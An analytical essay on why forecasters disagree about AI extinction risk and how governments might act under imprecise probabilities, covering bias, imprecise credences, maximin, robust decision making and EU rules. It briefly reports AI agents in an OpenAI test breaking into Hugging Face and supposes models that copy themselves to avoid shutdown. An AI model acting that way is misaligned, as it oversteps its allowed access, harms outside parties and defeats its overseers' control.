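Even the most active participants in the XPT mostly kept to their original estimates, and some of them blame the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said he spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

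These problems probably mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation if people in the adversarial collaboration also failed to agree after much more discussion. But that project deliberately chose people with extreme views, who may have been harder to persuade than the typical XPT participant.

The participants may also have had little new evidence to respond to. Someone who already knew the main arguments should not change her estimate just because she hears them again. On this view, the experts and superforecasters started with different priors, shared much the same evidence and reasonably continued to disagree. In 1976 the Israeli mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior must agree once each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem doesn't apply to people whose priors differ.

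The experts and superforecasters had something to learn from one another, because a skilled forecaster's disagreement is itself evidence, even if she gives no new argument. To ignore that evidence completely, each group had to think the other's judgement on this subject was almost worthless. Neither group had a track record on century-long questions, so neither had a good reason to trust only its own judgement.

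### Reacting too little and too much

In an experiment from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards told people about two bags of poker chips. One was 70% red and 30% blue, and the other was the reverse. He picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Most people said there was a 70% to 80% chance that it was the mostly red bag. The correct answer is 97%. Psychologists call this under-reaction to evidence *conservatism*.

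*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about extinction. If five unrelated stories each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they should raise an estimate of 10% to about 15%. A reader who treats each ratio as 1.5 will end up at about 46%.

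Another cause of over-reaction is *base-rate neglect*, or giving too little weight to the prior. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model a person who underweights her prior whenever she learns something new. The resulting error can be very large when the prior is small. Someone with a prior of 0.1% who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise her estimate to 0.3%. If she halves the prior's weight, by taking the square root of her prior odds, she will raise it to 8.7%.

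Vivid events have a special influence because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this *availability*. In a 1978 study, Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. The July break-in is easier to remember than all the tests in which AI agents stayed where they should. A reader who already expected about one such incident a year should hardly change her estimate after this one.

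Availability can also make people underestimate AI risk. When Carlsmith began to study the subject, he could picture burnt cities after a nuclear war and the symptoms of a deadly disease, but not how AI would kill anyone. He asked a colleague for help, who suggested "whirling knives". He now thinks that his inability to picture it was poor evidence that the risk was small.

*Confirmation bias* leads people to read mixed evidence as support for what they already believe. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Supporters and opponents each found more faults in the study that contradicted their view, and both groups said they were more convinced of their original views afterwards.

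Suppose two people both put the risk from AI at 10% and then read two reports, one with a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other with a ratio of 1/3. They should both stay at 10%. If one of them treats the reassuring report as only half as strong, with a ratio of 2/3, she ends at 18%. If the other does the same with the alarming report and uses 1.5, he ends at 5%. Doubting a surprising report can be reasonable, but these two started from the same estimate, so they can't both justify their corrections that way.

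Carlsmith remembers overhearing a worried person in 2018 say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This breaks the rule about expected changes, because if a dangerous test result would raise his estimate, a safe result has to lower it, at least slightly. Sceptics make the same mistake if they treat every year without a disaster as reassuring and every accident as a normal part of testing.

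Forecasters who state in advance what each result would mean, as those in the conditional-trees study did, find it harder to reinterpret the evidence later. The first of their questions will be answered in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether the forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

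## Ranges of probability and their use in public decisions

A government that has to decide now whether to pay for an AI safety measure can't wait until 2030 for those answers, so it has to use estimates that differ about eightfold between the median superforecaster and the median AI expert, and by far more between individuals. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the measure costs and what it would achieve.

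Suppose a measure costs 1 (in billions of dollars, say) and would fully prevent a disaster that would cost 200. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the expected loss without the measure is 200*p*, so the measure is worth taking when

200*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.5%.

If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, the expected loss is 0.76 and the government should not pay, but if the experts' estimate of 3% is right, the expected loss is 6 and it should. The government should also pay if the risk is 30%, so it can act without finding out whether the risk is 3% or 30%.

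Few measures remove a risk entirely. If this one removes only a tenth, the threshold rises to 5%, and people who put the risk at 3% and 30% now disagree about whether to adopt it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that an estimate of the risk from AI doesn't show how much any policy would change it. Analysts can estimate what the risk from an asteroid would be if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, but a government does need to estimate the risk both with and without the measure. The XPT and AI Impacts medians don't separate the two, because each is a single overall figure.

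### One number or a range

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. She has no statistics about such bags, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because she lacks evidence.

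Many philosophers think she should instead have a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%, which they call an *imprecise probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee that represents one person's beliefs. Each member has exact credences that obey the rules of probability, and updates them by Bayes's rule. The person has a definite opinion only where all the members agree. Here they agree that toothpaste is at least 10% likely, but disagree about whether it is more likely than a jellyfish.

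The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an exact probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, however clearly a person thinks. The statistician Peter Walley wrote in 1991 that beliefs based on little information should be indeterminate to reflect how little is known. The philosopher James Joyce developed the idea in 2005 and 2010. He distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who uses single numbers would give heads a probability of 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one with an unknown bias, while someone who uses ranges can give the second coin a range as wide as 0% to 100%.

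Defenders of exact credences reply that new evidence changes the 50% for the coin of unknown bias more than the 50% for the fair one. This is true, but it doesn't show why it would be reasonable to prefer bets with known odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

Combining exact probabilities can also produce a range. If an engineer knows that each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time, but not how their failures are linked, the engineer can say only that the chance of both failing is between 0% and 10%.

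The width of a range is an unreliable measure of how little someone knows. A person with plenty of evidence can still have a wide range of probabilities if two equally trustworthy witnesses contradict each other.

### When learning widens the range

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described an odd feature of ranges. Suppose a woman's credence in some claim is 10% to 80%, and a friend knows whether the claim is true. He paints over the heads and tails markings on a fair coin. If the claim is true, he writes it on the heads side and its denial on the tails side. If it is false, he swaps them. He then tosses the coin. Before she looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%.

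She then sees the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads is now 10% to 80%. If she had seen the denial, it would have become 20% to 90%. Philosophers call this widening from an exact 50% to a range *dilation*. White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with ranges, because she knew in advance that it would happen whichever side she saw. Seeing a sentence she knows little about also seems to give her no evidence about how a fair coin fell.

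A committee member who gives the claim a probability of 80% now gives heads 80% too, and would have given heads 20% after seeing the denial. These average to the original 50%, so this member has followed the rule that a coherent person's credence equals the average of her possible later ones. Every other member has followed it too. The members agreed about the coin at first and disagree now because they always disagreed about the claim. This is a good defence of dilation as a description of belief, but dilation can still cause trouble when the woman has to make a decision.

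A range can also be too wide for evidence to narrow. A range of 0% to 100% stays that wide after any amount of ordinary evidence, because such evidence can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that slightly narrower ranges don't have the problem. If a person starts with a range of 1% to 99% for the probability that the workshop coin is the heads-heavy model, ten heads in a row raise the bottom of her range to 99.8%. But she has to choose the ends of her starting range, and for AI risk that choice can be as arbitrary as choosing a single number.

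### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that perfectly rational credences are always exact, because nobody has a good account of how a person with a range should act. He imagines offering someone two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

| Bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

She knows in advance that she will be offered both, cares only about money, and won't change her mind about the weather in between. If she gave rain an exact probability, she would accept A if it was below 60% and B if it was above 40%, so she would always accept at least one.

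Now suppose her credence in rain is 10% to 80%. The expected value of A then ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and the expected value of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Most of the rules that philosophers had proposed allow her to decline a bet when some committee members favour it and others oppose it. She may therefore decline A and then B, and end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

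Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but she would then pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, which is as suspiciously exact as the single credence she wanted to avoid. She could narrow her range to 60% to 80% after declining A, and so accept B, but declining a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. She could also plan to accept B if she declines A. Elga objects that once A is gone, B has the same possible payoffs as it would if nobody had offered A, so her earlier choice shouldn't matter.

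Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They defend rules that allow her to decline both bets but don't require it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also note that Elga's reasoning would imply that any two goods can be compared, which few people believe.

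A government could make the mistake Elga describes by refusing to fund safety research because the risk from AI may be tiny, and also refusing to allow a profitable new use of AI because the risk may be large. Funding the research and allowing the new use might have been better than doing neither, whatever the risk. Officials who consider the two decisions together are likely to notice this, even without an exact probability.

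### Judging by the worst case

One rule for choosing with a range of probabilities is *maximin expected utility*. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range and picks the option for which this minimum is highest. With Ellsberg's urn, someone following this rule bets on red instead of black, because red has a probability of a third and black's could be zero.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga concedes that his argument does not work against this rule if the person looks ahead. She can foresee that if she declines A, she will also decline B and get nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. She therefore accepts both.

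The same foresight can lead the woman with the painted coin to pay to avoid information. Suppose she can bet on heads before or after she looks at the coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Before she looks, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After she looks, the lowest probability of heads in her range is 10% or 20%, so the worst expected value is a loss of $7.50 or $5, and she declines. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $2.50 to bet without looking rather than look first. A public body that worked this way might refuse to commission a safety test because an ambiguous result would leave it unable to act.

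Maximin also gives great influence to the most extreme estimate. In the example with the threshold of 0.5%, a government whose range is 0.38% to 3% compares a worst expected loss of 6 with a cost of 1, and adopts the measure. The bottom of its range makes no difference. If somebody then argues that the measure could itself cause the disaster, with a probability of up to 4%, the worst case with the measure becomes 1 + 200 × 4%, or 9. This is more than 6, so under maximin the government should do nothing, even if the argument is very speculative, as long as the 4% is included in the range.

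### Looking for a policy that rarely does badly

In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts start with the possible policies and consider how probable each future is only later. They calculate how each policy would turn out in many futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and find the conditions under which it would fail. They then revise the policy to deal with those conditions. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for a changing climate.

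Suppose a disaster would again cost 200. Better oversight costs 0.3 and prevents three quarters of the risk, while a pause in AI development costs 4 and prevents all of it. These figures are invented, and the table gives the total expected cost of each policy:

| Policy | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.76 | 6 | 60 |
| Better oversight | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
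| Pause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Oversight is the best policy at 0.38% and 3%, and only slightly worse than doing nothing at 0.1%. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 30 could therefore support it. It does badly at 30%, and a pause becomes better once the risk is above 7.4%. The government could adopt oversight now and prepare for a pause if a finding, such as independent proof that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, pushed its estimate above 7.4%.

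The policy that does acceptably in most futures may not be the best one in the future that happens. Analysts also need a reasonable model of what each policy would achieve, but nobody can say with any confidence how much of the risk a given kind of oversight would remove. Analysts still have to judge probabilities, too. Oversight looks excellent if they leave out the 30% column but could be a disaster if they include it, so they must decide whether 30% is plausible. The philosopher Seamus Bradley applied ranges of probability to climate decisions in his doctoral thesis and reached largely negative conclusions.

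### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep probabilities of human extinction from AI out of public policy. They do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of them. They also accept that such forecasts can be useful to researchers and private companies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that imposes a heavy burden on people needs to justify it to them, and that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

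She could point to past cases, but they think extinction from AI has no usable reference class.

Someone estimating a risk could also reason from a theory. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can reason in a similar way about asteroids, using data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people could control the system.

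When forecasters have no other basis for a probability, they rely on their own judgement, backed by their track record. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave extinction probabilities from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anybody could offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. They also argue that nobody can measure skill at this kind of forecast. They are right about extinction, although their sample-size argument is too strong.

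They then give reasons to suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and among those who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting may also attract people who already worry about extinction. Election forecasters with a shared bias would discover it after a few elections, but extinction forecasters get no such correction.

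Some of these points are weaker than they look. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the dangers of AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, which is hard to explain by commitment to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but by 2025 the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had.

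Finally, they worry about officials multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as a loss of 200 million instead of 200, because it also prevents all future lives, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.5% to 0.0000005%. Almost any estimate would then justify the measure, and almost any estimate for a rival disaster would justify acting against that disaster too. They are surely right that the calculation is then no longer a useful guide.

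They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is close to robust decision making, except that they rule out restrictions at the start.

### Replies

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. They also want policies that suit a range of estimates, and she asks which range. Readers can miss such differences when a forecast uses only words, because people interpret the same words differently. For example, 23 NATO officers differed widely in the percentages they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "almost no chance".

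She also argues that stating numbers makes people accountable. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspaper articles from the same weeks were divided on whether Russia would invade, and were much harder to combine or score. This example is good evidence for the value of forecasting wars, where forecasters can follow troop movements and soon learn the outcome, but weaker evidence for the value of forecasting extinction.

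Her own illustration shows, perhaps by accident, another kind of accountability, since numbers can reveal an inconsistency that the word "negligible" would hide. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's estimate of the total risk.

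A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader accepted that a good policy should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought it should also help if the risk is high.

Inaction also needs a justification. A government that rejects the measure costing 1 is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government may instead be rejecting it because it has no right to impose the cost without better evidence. The dispute is then about which side bears the burden of proof.

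### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because those people use high estimates to justify limiting others' freedom. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why forecasters might underestimate it. Their example is a ban on open releases of AI models, which let anyone download and modify a model. The companies and users such a ban would harm are entitled to a better reason for it than the median estimate from a survey.

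A burden of proof is a rule about when to act, and it shouldn't change what anybody believes. A jury that acquits a defendant for lack of proof may still think he probably did it. If a government corrects its estimate only for upward biases, the estimate will be too low. It would do better to form the most accurate estimate it can and then, if it wants to protect people's freedom, require a higher probability before acting, such as 1% instead of 0.5%.

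Decisions to release AI systems probably need defending too, not just restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that releases a powerful AI system also relies on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and people outside the company share the risk. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Governments require manufacturers of medicines and aircraft to show that their products are safe before selling them.

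Putting the whole burden of proof on AI developers would cause the opposite problem. An aircraft maker can test parts and cite decades of flights, but nobody could now prove that a much more capable AI system has less than a 0.5% chance of escaping control. With so little evidence, whichever side bears the whole burden will lose. It seems more reasonable for the burden to grow with the cost of a policy and to shrink as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. A duty to report accidents would then need little justification, while a long halt to AI development would need a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk would also need evidence.

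### Stating how much is known

In 2009 the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed criteria for grading the knowledge behind a probability. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the processes. It is weak if the assumptions are crude, data are missing, experts disagree, or the processes are poorly understood. By this standard, the XPT's 0.004% for extinction from natural causes rests on fairly strong knowledge and its figures for AI on weak knowledge.

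Wilson and colleagues explain that the grade is mainly for the people who will use the assessment. It can help them decide whether to proceed, change the plan or collect more data first. An assessor can also report a range, such as a 25% to 50% chance that an AI model gives false information.

Forecasters are harder to hold accountable for ranges than for single probabilities, though. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A tournament therefore can't reward an honest range the way the Brier score rewards an honest 10%. A forecaster who reports a single probability with a grade can still be scored on the probability.

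Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction forecasts rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about them vary widely. How far new information could move the estimate matters most when a government is deciding whether to act now or wait.

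Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, and a year of research would show which. If the government takes the measure now, it spends 1. If it waits, it will spend 1 if the risk is 3% or accept an expected loss of 0.76 if the risk is 0.38%, an average of 0.88. The research is therefore worth up to 0.12, as long as the disaster can't happen during that year. If the two possibilities were 3% and 30%, the government would take the measure in either case, so the research would be worth nothing for this decision.

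### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess *systemic risks*, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Jackson and colleagues explain that signatories must do both risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus in 2026 on which methods qualify. California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 also leave most details unspecified.

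The Code allows a company to give a range of percentages with a range of damages, or only a verbal rating such as "moderate", instead of an exact probability. This makes sense for loss of control, where an exact figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But if two companies ran the same tests and reported "moderate" and "unlikely", a regulator couldn't tell whether they disagreed. A range with a grade for the knowledge behind it would be easier to compare than a verbal rating, and a regulator could check whether the whole range is above or below the level at which it would act.
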